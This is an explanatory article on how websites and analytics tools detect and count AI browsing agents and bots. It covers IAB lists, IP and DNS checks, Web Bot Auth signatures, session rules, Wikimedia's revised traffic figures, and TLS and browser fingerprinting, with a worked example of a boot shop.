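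Adobe Analytics gives customers more control. An administrator can choose whether to apply the IAB list to each report suite, a separate set of data with its own settings, and can upload more rules. Adobe's *Understand and configure bot rules* recommends applying at least the IAB list, but suggests trying it on a small report suite first to estimate the effect. That trial would also give the owner a rough count of listed bots that run the tag.

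Google is more open about advertising than about analytics. An advertiser can look up how many clicks Google marked as invalid in each campaign on each day. Google's *Description of Methodology* estimates that about 80% of invalid click traffic is GIVT. If the boot shop's campaign is typical and has 1,000 invalid clicks, routine checks such as the IAB list would account for about 800. The estimate can cover only traffic that Google recognised as invalid, so it doesn't show what share of all bots is easy to find. Bots that Google missed are counted among the valid clicks. The 800 would also include duplicate-click patterns and other problems unrelated to AI agents.

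According to the same document, Google does almost all of this filtering after serving the ad. A bot that requests an ad normally receives it, with no sign that Google has flagged the visit. Google then removes the click or impression before billing. Historically, it has blocked less than 2% of ad requests in advance.

### The Adalytics study

The Adalytics report of March 2025 suggests that filters still miss some declared bots, which should be the easiest to filter if they are on a list that every accredited company must apply. For page views that it knew bots had made, Adalytics checked which ads appeared and how verification companies' code labelled the visits. Many of these bots declared themselves in the user-agent string, ran in known data centres and had no long-term cookies, so an ad seller should have been able to tell that no person was there.

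In the study, Integral Ad Science's publisher tool appeared to label 17% of declared bots' page views as human, even though those bots' user-agent strings had been on the IAB list since 2013. The tool is a pixel, a small piece of measurement code in the page. This 17% is the study's most useful figure for judging a filter, though Integral Ad Science disputes the study's claims.

Adalytics also looked at Scibids, a DoubleVerify subsidiary that uses AI to target ads. Advertisers that seemed to be using it included the Government of Ontario and the insurer Progressive. Some of the ads Scibids targeted appeared to reach declared bots, as did ads for Scibids itself, which Google served.

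DoubleVerify says that most of the report's examples came from URLScan, an undeclared bot. If that is right, the case that companies ignored declared identity is weaker, because the list could not have caught URLScan. DoubleVerify's reply does not address the 17% figure, which covers only listed bots.

An ad can also be served without the advertiser being charged for it. Google filters traffic after the event, so an observer will regularly see bots receive ads that the advertiser never pays for. An ad appearing in a bot's browser is therefore weak evidence of wasted money unless billing records confirm the charge. The pixel's labels are a more direct test because they show how a company classified the visitor, though the company might still correct them before reporting final totals.

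If Adalytics read the labels correctly, the pixel's sensitivity, the share of bot visits it flagged, was at most 83% for these bots. On a plain reading of the IAB's algorithm, it should have been 100%. The miss rate of at least 17% is a reason to test a filter on known visits before trusting its count, even when the filter only has to match names on a list. It can't serve as a correction factor for AI agents, because it applies to one tool and one set of bots. The boot shop could easily test its own filter by sending a few declared agents to its site and checking whether its reports leave them out.

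### Checking a name against an address

The scraper in the boot shop's log copied OpenAI's string but would have trouble faking OpenAI's network address. A server sends its reply to the address the request came from, so a scraper that gave a false address would not receive the page. OpenAI publishes a file of the addresses OAI-SearchBot uses. If 192.0.2.10 is in the file and 203.0.113.5 is not, the shop can confirm the real crawler and reject the scraper. Google also published address ranges for its user-triggered agents on 20 March 2026, the day it added Google-Agent to its documentation, according to Google's *Changelog*.

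Another method is a reverse lookup in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, which takes an address and returns a name. When a visitor calling itself YandexBot, the Russian search engine's crawler, arrived from 213.180.203.138, Willison ran a reverse lookup and got a name ending in spider.yandex.com. Whoever controls an address can choose the name that a reverse lookup returns, so a careful check also looks up that name to see whether Yandex's own records give the same address.

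Requests to a site behind a CDN arrive from the CDN's machines, so the site has to be careful which address it checks. In Willison's log, the visitor's address was in extra headers (labelled fields sent with a request). If the boot shop instead checked the address that connected directly to its server against OpenAI's file, it could reject every genuine crawler.

An address can also pass from one company to another. If an AI company rents servers from a cloud provider, the provider owns the addresses and may later give them to another customer. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that little then binds a published address to the company using it. A dedicated block of addresses avoids this problem, but it is expensive and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. OpenAI warns sites not to rely solely on addresses seen in their logs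 over a short period, because its crawlers' infrastructure may change. An analyst who checks last year's log against today's file could therefore reject real crawlers and accept traffic from other sources. Saving a dated copy of the file each month would avoid most of these errors.

Correctly identifying a visitor may not explain why it came. About a minute after ChatGPT agent opened Willison's test page, Microsoft's Bingbot requested it too, and in a repeat of the test so did YandexBot. Microsoft's checking tool confirmed Bingbot's address. Both crawlers were genuine, but they came because Willison had switched on Crawler Hints, a Cloudflare feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. Willison had at first mistakenly concluded that ChatGPT was leaking the page's address to search engines.

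### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme that ChatGPT's cloud browser uses, replaces the address with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's operator keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a public key, which can check those signatures but cannot create new ones. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, set out the procedure in their draft. For the request that Willison logged, it works as follows:

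1. OpenAI publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on chatgpt.com.
2. Before requesting the page, the agent's software assembles a short text for signing. This must include the website's domain or the full page address, the place where OpenAI publishes its keys, the times at which the signature starts and expires, an identifier for the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth". OpenAI also included the page's path and the type of request.
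3. The software signs this text with the private key and adds three headers to the request. `Signature` holds the signature itself, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers and when it expires, and `Signature-Agent` names chatgpt.com as the place to find the key.
4. The website, or the CDN in front of it, fetches the key directory from chatgpt.com and selects the key with the right identifier. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.
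5. It rebuilds the text from the request it has received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if somebody has changed any part that the signature covers, or if the signature has expired.

In the boot shop's log, this would identify the browsing agent that the IAB list counted as a person, provided the shop or its CDN recorded the result. ChatGPT agent put an ordinary Chrome string in its `User-Agent` header and its real identity in `Signature-Agent`, so a filter that reads only user-agent strings treats it as undeclared. An analytics tag can't read `Signature-Agent` either, because a script in the page has no access to the headers the browser sent when requesting that page. The analytics company might see a signature on the tag's own report if the agent also signs that request.

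Signatures expire because anyone who obtains a signed request can send it again, and the copy will pass the check until the signature expires. The copy works for any page on the site if the signature covers only the domain, but for just one page if it also covers the path, as OpenAI's did. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. OpenAI's was valid for one hour, and Willison's site received it about two seconds after it was created. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has received a signature before.

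A stolen private key would be more serious, since the thief could sign new requests as OpenAI. The draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. OpenAI would remove the key from its directory, but a website with a saved copy of the directory would keep accepting the key until it next refreshed the file, which could take up to a day if the directory allows copies to last that long.

A website that checks signatures carelessly can also attribute a genuine one to the wrong company. Suppose a scraper's owner publishes a key on their own domain, and the boot shop saves it after the scraper's first visit. The scraper then signs a request with that key but names chatgpt.com in `Signature-Agent`. If the shop looks up keys by identifier alone, it finds the scraper's key, validates the signature, and credits the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI can't notice the error, because the shop never consults OpenAI's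 directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up each key by its identifier together with the address where it was published.

A check can also fail when the request is genuine, for example because the key directory is down. Meunier and Major advise keeping these "unverified" requests separate from both verified and invalid ones. This also helps with counting, because an outage at chatgpt.com could otherwise look like a fall in visits from ChatGPT or a rise in forgeries.

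### What a signature identifies

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the visit. Anybody can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests. The boot shop would then know that Tuesday's and Friday's visitors used the same domain, but it might not know who was behind it. This is hardly a problem for chatgpt.com, because its owner is well known. For less familiar domains, a site has to rely on something other than the signature. Cloudflare, for example, makes operators register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified.

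The more agents share a key, the less precisely a signature identifies any one of them. According to Rijo, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that other companies use to run agents, signs its browser traffic with a key for the whole service, and separate keys for each customer are still planned. The boot shop could attribute a visit to Amazon's service, but could not tell from the signature which company built the agent. If an agent works through a remote browser, the agent and the browser can each sign the same request under their own names. The shop could then identify both, but the signatures would not prove that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

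The customer who sent the agent remains unidentified. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it, but a signature from chatgpt.com is the same for all of them. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. A shared signature limits counting as well as attribution, since fifty signed visits might come from fifty customers or from one. In November 2026, Rijo reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites act on a single account behind a shared agent. Such an identifier could help a site tell these cases apart, with some loss of privacy for customers.

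### Standardisation and use

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a finished standard. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that was published as an internet specification in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed applying it to bots in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group that October. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives April 2026 as the date for sending a specification to the IETF's steering group for approval. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's text as its own draft only on 1 September. The draft may still change, and it will lapse in March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

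Companies started using the scheme long before the working group had a draft. OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check the signatures from ChatGPT's cloud browser. They list the browser under older names such as ChatGPT Agent, so a shop that searches its security reports for the current name may not find it. Rijo reports that Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare to build agent payment systems on the same foundation.

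Google is more cautious, signing only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog, and calling its use of the scheme experimental. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings too. A site that counted only signed requests would miss some genuine visits from Google-Agent, and a site that treated every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name as a forgery would reject those visits.

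### Visitors that don't identify themselves

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature does not show that a visitor is automated, human or trying to hide. The IETF working group has also excluded from its scope any technique for distinguishing people from bots that don't take part. Claude in Chrome could visit the boot shop from a customer's own browser with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, and the checks on names, addresses and signatures would not distinguish it from the customer.

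A company's declared traffic may not include everything the company sends. Cloudflare, for instance, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers alongside its declared ones. A verified name is good evidence of who sent a particular visit, but a site cannot treat its count of verified visits from OpenAI or Perplexity as that company's total.

Verified visits give only a minimum count of agent visits, and that minimum can change even when the traffic doesn't. Suppose the shop had 10,000 sessions in October. Sixty carried valid signatures from ChatGPT's cloud browser and 15 from Google-Agent, so at least 75 came from agents. The signatures put no useful upper limit on how many of the other 9,925 did too. Now suppose Google had been signing one Google-Agent session in ten and begins signing all of them in November. With the same visitors, the shop would count 150 signed Google-Agent sessions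 instead of 15, and its minimum would rise from 75 to 210.

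## Session rules and traffic anomalies

Of the boot shop's 10,000 sessions in October, 9,925 carried no valid signature. An analytics tool can look for automation among them by examining what each visitor did, such as how many pages it opened and how quickly. Rules based on this behavior need no cooperation from the visitor, but the tool first has to decide which requests belong together.

### Grouping requests into sessions

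A server log lists requests one by one, so early research on robots began by reconstructing sessions. *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives* (2013) grouped requests with the same network address and user-agent string, and started a new session whenever the gap between two requests exceeded a time limit. It then calculated each session's browsing speed, average gap between requests, variation in those gaps, and ratio of image files to pages. These measures suited simple robots, because a script that collects text can request pages faster and more regularly than a person and has no reason to download images.

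*Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing* (2017) adds session length and repeated requests to the usual measures. It reports that machine learning on these measures worked considerably better than fixed procedures, which a well-built bot can evade. *Contrasting Web Robot and Human Behaviors with Network Models* (2018) also uses the order of requests, linking two files whenever a visitor requested one right after the other.

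Analytics tags usually recognise a browser by its cookie instead of its IP address. Google's *About Analytics sessions* gives the usual half-hour timeout and sets no limit on a session's length. Adobe's *Visits* gives the same timeout, but a visit also ends after 12 hours of continuous activity, after 2,500 hits (reports from the tag), or if more than 100 hits arrive in the first 100 seconds, a pattern Adobe regards as typical of bots.

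Adobe's 2,500-hit limit ends a visit but still counts it. If a crawler ran Adobe's tag on 10,000 pages, one every two seconds, the limit would split its activity into four visits, all of which would stay in the report unless another filter caught them. *What is a visit?*, from the analytics company Piano, describes a rule that excludes traffic, but only beyond 250,000 events in a visit. Piano also ends every visit at midnight, so a program would have to send nearly three events a second all day to reach that limit.

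### What the rules look for

The table lists the common rules, the people each may wrongly flag, and how each applies to a browsing agent doing a single task.

| Rule | Automation it catches | People it may flag | Browsing agent on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High request rate | Fast crawlers | Staff sharing an office address | Usually below the limit |
| Many pages per session | Crawlers reading a whole site | Keen comparison shoppers | Opens a handful |
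| Very short time on page | Scripts that move on at once | People who know where to click | Often pauses between actions |
| Missing images or scripts | Fetchers, simple scrapers | People who block scripts | Loads both |
| Round-the-clock activity | Monitoring tools, slow crawlers | Shift workers on one address | Finishes in minutes |
| Data-centre origin | Programs on rented servers | People using remote desktops | Caught in the cloud, missed at home |
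| Surge from one place or browser version | New crawlers, botnets | Readers of a popular news story | Adds little to the total |

Site owners often have to set the limits themselves. Adobe's *Common bot signatures* suggests sorting visitors by page views per visit and looking for a sharp drop, since bots commonly view several hundred or several thousand pages per visit. This method separates crawlers from people well, but it groups an agent that opens seven pages with human visitors.

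In *Shy Guys*, Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) present a recent variant of the missing-images rule. It combines checks on the user-agent string with checks on requests for the favicon, the small icon that a browser shows in a page's tab. The method is easy to apply because it needs only standard server records. A scraper that reads only text can skip the icon, but a browsing agent in Chrome normally requests it, even without trying to look human, because Chrome does so automatically.

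Anomaly rules look at totals instead of individual visitors, and they can remove odd data without establishing who or what produced it. Iowa State University's *Invasion of the Bot Traffic* tells the university's website editors to suspect bots if page views more than double in a month and other signs appear. It warns that a rise from 10 views to 100 may just mean that a post did well. When Pew Research Center (2026) analysed Wikipedia's most-read articles, it dropped any article with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because human readers normally use a mixture of mobile and other devices. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra, whose views had risen because Google's voice assistant used her name in an example query.

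### A rate rule at the boot shop

Suppose the boot shop flags any visitor that opens more than 30 pages in ten minutes. It works from its server log and treats requests with the same IP address and user-agent string as one visitor. One lunchtime, twelve employees at a nearby office see an email about a sale and each open four pages. Their employer gives everyone the same browser, and all their requests leave through one IP address.

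| Visitor | Pages in ten minutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | 600 | Automated (right) |
| Browsing agent | 7, all within three minutes | Human (wrong) |
| Twelve office workers | 48 | Automated (wrong) |
| One customer at home | 9 | Human (right) |

No other limit would classify all four correctly. A limit of six pages would flag the agent but also the customer at home. A limit of 50 would not flag the office workers and would still flag this crawler, but it would miss a crawler that slowed to four pages a minute.

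Grouping by cookie would separate the office workers, since each browser has its own cookie. However, a crawler that discarded its cookie after every page would then look like 600 visitors who each opened one page. The choice of grouping therefore matters as much as the limit, and a disguised crawler can exploit whichever grouping the shop uses.

### An agent with one task

A browsing agent opens only as many pages as its task requires, while a crawler opens many because its operator wants the whole site. If a thousand customers each send an agent to the boot shop, the shop may receive 7,000 automated page views. But agents running on customers' own computers each arrive from a different connection, in a separate short session.

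Rules that measure engagement may even favour such an agent. Google's *[GA4] Session* calls a session "engaged" if it lasts longer than ten seconds, has at least two page views or includes a key event, an action that the site owner has marked as important. A session with seven page views in three minutes meets the first two conditions.

Treating short, direct visits as suspicious would risk flagging people as agents. In research on how agents behave, Akamai found that the people its model mistook for agents had usually opened a page, clicked one link and left. Someone checking the boot shop's opening hours does much the same.

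Agents might still show up in the site's totals, but probably not as a surge. If 200 of the shop's 10,000 sessions come from agents and that number doubles, total sessions rise by only 2%, far short of Iowa State's warning sign. A sale or a rainy weekend could easily change the total by more.

Agents that run in a company's cloud are easier to detect because a data-centre rule can find them. A rate rule might also find them if the company sends many customers' visits through a few addresses. The rule would then treat the agents as one very busy visitor, as it would office workers who share an address. It would correctly flag the traffic as automated, but the shop might count fifty customers' agents as one in its estimate.

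### When a person and an agent take turns

An agent in a customer's own browser may control only part of a session. *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions*, by the analytics software vendor Snowplow, describes a person who arrives on a page, tells an agent to book a flight and returns when it has finished. The cookie stays the same throughout, so the analytics tool normally records one session.

At the boot shop, a customer opens six pages between 10:00 and 10:10. An agent then takes over and opens seven more by 10:13, and the customer returns at 10:15 and opens one last page to pay. The session has 14 page views in 15 minutes, seven of them from the agent. The shop would get a wrong count whether it kept or discarded the whole session, as with the closely mixed traffic in the MRC's rules.

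The session's average page rate hides the handover from agent to customer. The agent opened more than two pages a minute and the customer about one every two minutes, but the average is just under one a minute, which is unremarkable. If the customer had returned at 10:50, the half-hour timeout would have produced a second session containing only the payment.

A customer and an agent can also be active at the same time. Adobe counts activity in several tabs of one browser as a single visit, so if a customer read reviews in one tab while an agent filled the basket in another, the visit would mix events from both.

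Some detection products nevertheless give each session a single label. Transmit Security's *Sessions* documents a tool that lists sessions as either "Autonomous" or "Human". CHEQ, which sells bot protection, instead checks whether the browser has Claude's Chrome extension installed, whether the extension is running now, and whether it ran earlier in the session. In the boot shop's example, the checks at 10:15 would show that the extension was installed and had run earlier but was not running then. That describes the visit better than either label, though the shop would still need the time of each handover to divide the page views. Changes in typing and mouse movement may help find those times.

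Snowplow warns that engagement measures "collapse" when agents take over, but this depends on the measure. The customer may spend less time reading and see fewer promotions, but the session would still count as engaged under Google's definition.

Classifying sessions as either "human" or "bot" can also fail when an agent controls the whole session. In a controlled test, Osswald's *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two classifiers limited to those labels called 39.1% and 34.5% of agent sessions human. After Osswald added "agent" as a third label, the classifiers identified agents perfectly in all 30 runs. The available labels therefore affect the count, but the perfect score is unlikely to carry over to ordinary traffic. Osswald reports that the classifiers were recognising traces of the browser-automation software, which an agent built on different software might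 not leave.

### Wikimedia's revised history

In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation found that a flaw in such rules had considerably distorted a published trend. It classifies page views as "spider" (declared bots), "automated" (undeclared bots that its rules catch) or "user" (everything else), and uses the "user" count as its figure for human readership.

Wikimedia designed its rules for detecting undeclared bots to catch large, sharp spikes in traffic, such as one in views of the English Wikipedia article on line shafts. At the time, bots made up about 20% of reported traffic, and staff thought the real share might be 5–8% higher. Wikimedia began counting the views caught by these rules as "automated" on 29 April 2020. Those views had previously counted as "user", so Wikimedia planned to keep including them in headline figures until mid-2021 to allow fair comparisons with earlier years.

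In May 2025, Wikimedia's readership in Brazil appeared to rise sharply. *NEW BUG REPORT* (2025), the Wikimedia engineers' public record of their investigation, puts Brazilian "user" page views at 1.5 billion, up from 275 million a year earlier. These views came from 300 million separate devices, in a country of a little over 200 million people. Most of the traffic had no referrer, and the new devices arrived without cookies. Worldwide, "user" page views were up 9% from a year earlier.

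The data-centre rule did not help on 25 May because 99% of Brazil's "user" traffic came from outside cloud services. Cloud services had accounted for 99% of such traffic during an earlier surge from Singapore. The Brazilian requests also used many different user-agent strings, so the classifier divided them among many apparent visitors, each with few page views.

The classifier could also miss fast bots that opened only a few pages. It treated visitors with more than 30 page views a minute as automated, but it first accepted as human anyone with fewer than ten page views in the period it examined. A bot that opened nine pages in ten seconds, a rate of 54 a minute, would pass as human. The engineers planned to check the rate first, and then found a more useful signal.

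The bots were requesting many "diff" pages, which show what changed between two versions of an article. A crawler that follows every link will reach these pages constantly. Editors use them too, so the engineers looked for groups of addresses. The new rule covered addresses that opened several diff pages within 24 hours, and groups of addresses in one country that requested diffs of the same article within an hour. It could catch bots whose individual visits looked harmless.

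In an early test, this approach removed about 85% of "user" traffic on 25 May, leaving a level close to normal. The test evidently covered a limited area, since worldwide traffic had risen by only 9%. The figure is plausible for Brazil, where about 82% of May's page views were in excess of the previous year's total. On 12 April, which the engineers used as an ordinary day, it removed 3–4%, which may have included both real readers and bots that the old rules had missed. The engineers worked on reducing false positives before putting the rule into use.

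Wikimedia's engineers also recalculated past figures. *Backfill datasets affected by automated traffic detection issues* lists 34 data-processing jobs that they reran for 21 March to 31 August. Wikimedia normally deletes detailed request data after 90 days. It had extended the limit for this investigation, but the data for the first days of April was already gone when the engineers needed it. The monthly device counts therefore follow the old rules up to April 2025 and the new ones from May, so a difference between those two months reflects the change in the filter as well as any change in readership.

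The recalculation reversed the reported trend. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* notes that human visits had previously seemed to be holding up. In October 2025, Wikimedia's Marshall Miller announced that human page views over the preceding few months were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. If that 8% fall and the earlier 9% rise applied to the same month, every 100 human page views in 2024 would correspond to 109 a year later under the old rules and 92 under the new ones, so the new rules would have moved about 16% of supposedly human page views to "automated".

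The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, quotes Miller's warning that "our bot detection systems apply different rules at different points in time". Wikimedia applied the new rule to the 2025 figures but not to the 2024 figures used for comparison. On 12 April 2025, the rule removed 3–4% of page views. If it would have removed the same share in 2024, the like-for-like decline would be only 4–5%. That adjustment may be too large, because Brazil's surge had been building since January and some of its bots were probably active on the test day. Wikimedia probably could not recalculate the 2024 figures, because it would no longer have had the detailed request data for that year.

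Other figures also show a decline, though they measure different things. Wikimedia publishes average monthly page views for all its projects, excluding only declared spiders. That average fell about 7%, from 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024 to 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025. It includes both "user" and "automated" page views, so moving views from one group to the other should not affect it, but some of the fall could be in bot traffic. The Signpost (2026) cites data from the analytics company Similarweb showing 23% fewer visits to Wikipedia in 2025 than in 2022.

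The revised filter and these figures do not show why readers left. Miller blamed generative AI and social media, but The Signpost pointed out that Wikimedia's post gave no analysis to support this. The investigation also did not publicly identify who ran the bots. An engineer linked part of the surge to one operator active from about 25 April but withheld the identifying details. The bots followed every link, which suggests scraping rather than AI agents acting for readers.

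The new rule soon became inadequate. Wikimedia's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) reports that "user" page views rose by about 260% in Vietnam and more than doubled in Hong Kong and the Philippines. On the peak day, most of the sampled Vietnamese traffic came through an internet provider whose home connections scrapers were known to use. The address rule caught part of the new activity, but much of it was still counted as human. In Wikimedia's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, volunteers complained that they could no longer rely on the page-view statistics and had no alternative.

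On 7 April 2026, Wikimedia added a list of connection fingerprints to its filter and was already preparing to recalculate the figures again. The engineer responsible argued against letting entries on the list expire automatically, because traffic from the incident could then be counted as human again without anyone noticing.

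## Fingerprints of the network connection and the browser

The connection fingerprints that Wikimedia added to its filter in April 2026 depend on the software that opens a connection, regardless of the name it gives or how few pages it reads. A website can build a fingerprint from details that arrive in four stages. The boot shop's server first receives a connection from an IP address, then negotiates encryption with the visitor's software, and then reads the request headers. If the visitor runs JavaScript, a script in the page can also collect details of the browser's screen, processor and settings.

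### The IP address and its network

An IP address shows which network a visitor is using. Lookup services can give the network's owner and approximate location, and many also flag addresses that belong to hosting companies. An agent running in a customer's own browser uses the customer's home IP address.

Cloud agents can also arrive from home IP addresses. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI agents with older bots and with people. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern each arrived through more than 30 networks, and only 1–2% of their addresses belonged to hosting companies. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which relay traffic through home connections. ChatGPT Agent always came through Cloudflare's network, and a lookup service classed 88% of its addresses as hosting.

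Lists of suspect addresses have gaps even for ordinary bots. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought fake visits from 20 services in late 2023. About 83% of the 507,080 requests came from networks on public block lists, but a commercial list of individual addresses covered only 16%. Flagging whole networks would catch far more bots, but it would also flag any people who use those networks through an employer or a VPN. Ivie and colleagues note that one industry list of data centres avoids this error by including only addresses where nobody expects human traffic, so it omits data centres that people and programs share.

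### The TLS handshake and JA4

Most websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). The visitor's software starts the connection with a Client Hello message, which lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that the software supports. This message is readable because the two sides have not yet agreed on a key. Chrome's lists differ from those of a typical Python script, even if the script copies Chrome's user-agent string.

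In 2017, researchers at Salesforce released JA3, which condensed these lists into a short code. JA3 kept the extensions in their original order, so it became much less useful in early 2023, when Chrome began shuffling that order on every connection. That September, the security company FoxIO released a replacement, JA4, which sorts the lists first so that shuffling has no effect.

Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a 2024 article for Cloudflare, give the JA4 of Chrome on Linux as `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`. It breaks down as follows:

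| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t` | The connection uses TCP, the older way of carrying web traffic; `q` would mean the newer QUIC |
| `13` | TLS version 1.3 |
| `d` | The visitor asked for a domain name |
| `15` | Number of cipher suites |
| `16` | Number of extensions |
| `h2` | The visitor's software wants to use HTTP/2 |
| `8daaf6152771` | A hash (a short code computed from longer data) of the cipher suites |
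| `02713d6af862` | A hash of the extensions and signature methods |

Fayolle and colleagues found in their tests that ChatGPT Agent's JA4 fingerprint began with `t13d2812h2`, which means the agent offered 28 cipher suites and only 12 extensions. They suggest that OpenAI chose this combination so that the agent could connect to older websites. No other tool in their study produced the same JA4.

Claude for Chrome is an extension, so Chrome itself opens the connection and sends its usual Client Hello. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bıçakcı, 2026) states that JA4 cannot distinguish a person from a program that drives a real browser. JA4 does catch simple scripts that change only their user-agent string or IP address.

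Jarad and Bıçakcı's best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.973 at separating bad bots from other software in a community database of JA4 records. That score probably overstates how well JA4 alone can separate them. They labelled a record as a bad bot if its application name contained "bot", but also gave the classifier that name as an input. They also left out well-known crawlers such as Googlebot.

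A JA4 fingerprint identifies a type of software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to attribute agents, cites earlier research showing that many applications can share one TLS fingerprint. A single browser can also have several fingerprints. Chrome produces one JA4 over TCP and another over QUIC, and the JA4 can change again when the browser resumes an earlier connection.

Browser updates change the code too. Bocharov and Martinetti report that some Cloudflare customers blocked an unfamiliar JA3 fingerprint, then found that it belonged to a new browser release. If the boot shop counted unfamiliar fingerprints as agents, its estimate could jump whenever Chrome updated. Cloudflare now gives customers data on each JA4 fingerprint, such as the share of its requests in the past hour that carried a browser's user-agent string.

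The shop can record a visitor's handshake only if the visitor connects directly to its server. If the shop uses a CDN, the visitor connects to the CDN, which then opens its own connection to the shop. When two simple scrapers visited a test site run by Fayolle and colleagues through Cloudflare, the site's server recorded Cloudflare's JA4. An analytics tag can't record the handshake, because scripts in a page have no access to it.

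### Request headers

Once the connection is encrypted, the browser sends its request with headers that include the user-agent string, any cookies and usually the visitor's preferred languages. *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes JA4H, a companion to JA4 that summarises these headers. In one example from Chrome, the first part of the JA4H code ends in `enus`, for American English, while the same part for a piece of malware ends in `0000` because the malware sent no language.

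APNIC calls a missing language header a clear sign of a bot. Checking for it works for simple scripts, but an agent working in a customer's Chrome sends the customer's language preferences. ChatGPT Agent also sends its Web Bot Auth signature in the headers.

### What JavaScript can read

A script in the page can read the screen size, the number of processor cores, the time zone, the installed fonts and plugins, and whether the browser allows access to features such as the camera or notifications. It can also read `navigator.webdriver`, a setting that browsers switch on when certain automation tools control them. Fayolle and colleagues found that this setting still revealed the standard automation tools Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer.

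When an agent runs on the customer's computer, the fingerprinting script reads that computer's screen and processor. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all produced the same browser fingerprint on the same Mac. Cookies can carry over too. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, at least one cookie appeared in both Claude for Chrome's visits and human visits.

An agent running on a user's computer doesn't necessarily inherit the settings of the user's browser. When Browser Use ran on the researchers' own laptops, it started with fresh cookies and refused most permissions. Claude for Chrome's permissions were closer to those in the human visits. Whether an agent works in the user's existing browser or launches a new one can therefore matter more than whose computer it runs on.

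### Checking whether the details agree

A visitor can easily change one detail, but a convincing disguise requires changing every related detail to match. If the user-agent string names Chrome but the handshake comes from a Python library, the visitor is probably a script. Chrome also reports its version to JavaScript through `userAgentData`, which a site can compare with the user-agent string. Using this comparison, Fayolle and colleagues found that Crawl4AI, an AI tool for collecting web pages, identified itself as an older version of Chrome than it was.

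Venugopalan and colleagues systematically looked for contradictions in the fake visits they had bought. Visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83 different screen sizes, although real iPhones had only 12. One seller had promised visitors from Europe, and more than 99% of its requests came from IP addresses in European time zones, but only 56% came from browsers that reported a European time zone.

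To find such contradictions, they took pairs of related attributes and counted how many values of one appeared with each value of the other. They examined the pairs with suspiciously many combinations and turned the impossible combinations into rules. They also checked for changes over time, such as the same cookie returning with a different number of processor cores.

| Requests detected | Product alone | With checks within a visit | With checks over time | With both |
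|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 55.4% | 76.0% | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| BotD | 47.1% | 70.3% | 48.1% | 70.9% |

DataDome and BotD are commercial bot detectors. Checks within a single visit produced nearly all of the improvement.

The rules also wrongly flagged about 70 of 2,206 requests from students, and correctly passed the other 96.84%. Venugopalan and colleagues think the flagged students were probably experimenting with tools that change the user-agent string. The rules flagged every visit from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, because the time zone it reported didn't match the IP address.

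These bots came from sellers of fake traffic in 2023, so the detection rates don't apply to AI agents. Some agents would fail similar checks. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern reported New York time on a Mac where other agents reported Los Angeles time. If Claude for Chrome leaves the customer's real browser unchanged, it would pass because all of its technical details belong to the customer's computer.

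### Six agents on instrumented test sites

Fayolle and colleagues built ten test sites to find out whether these details could separate AI agents from people and from each other. One site had no protection, and the others used defences such as CAPTCHAs. Each page showed a clock, a randomly generated page number and a form. To complete a visit, an agent had to submit a name, some text, the page number and the cookie that the site had set. The page number showed that the agent was using a live page rather than a stored copy. Crawl4AI, which is designed to collect content, only had to return the page number.

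For each visit, the researchers recorded the network packets, the server log and a browser fingerprint, and matched these records by page number, cookie and network address. They started 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026.

| Visitor | Where it ran | Visits started |
|---|---|---|
| People | Authors' laptops | 40 |
| Three simple scrapers | Authors' laptops | 30 |
| Three browser-automation tools | Authors' laptops | 300 |
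| OpenClaw | Authors' laptops | 114 |
| Claude for Chrome | Authors' laptops | 124 |
| Crawl4AI | Authors' laptops | 150 |
| Browser Use | Laptops and cloud | 420 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Cloud | 65 |
| Skyvern | Cloud | 206 |

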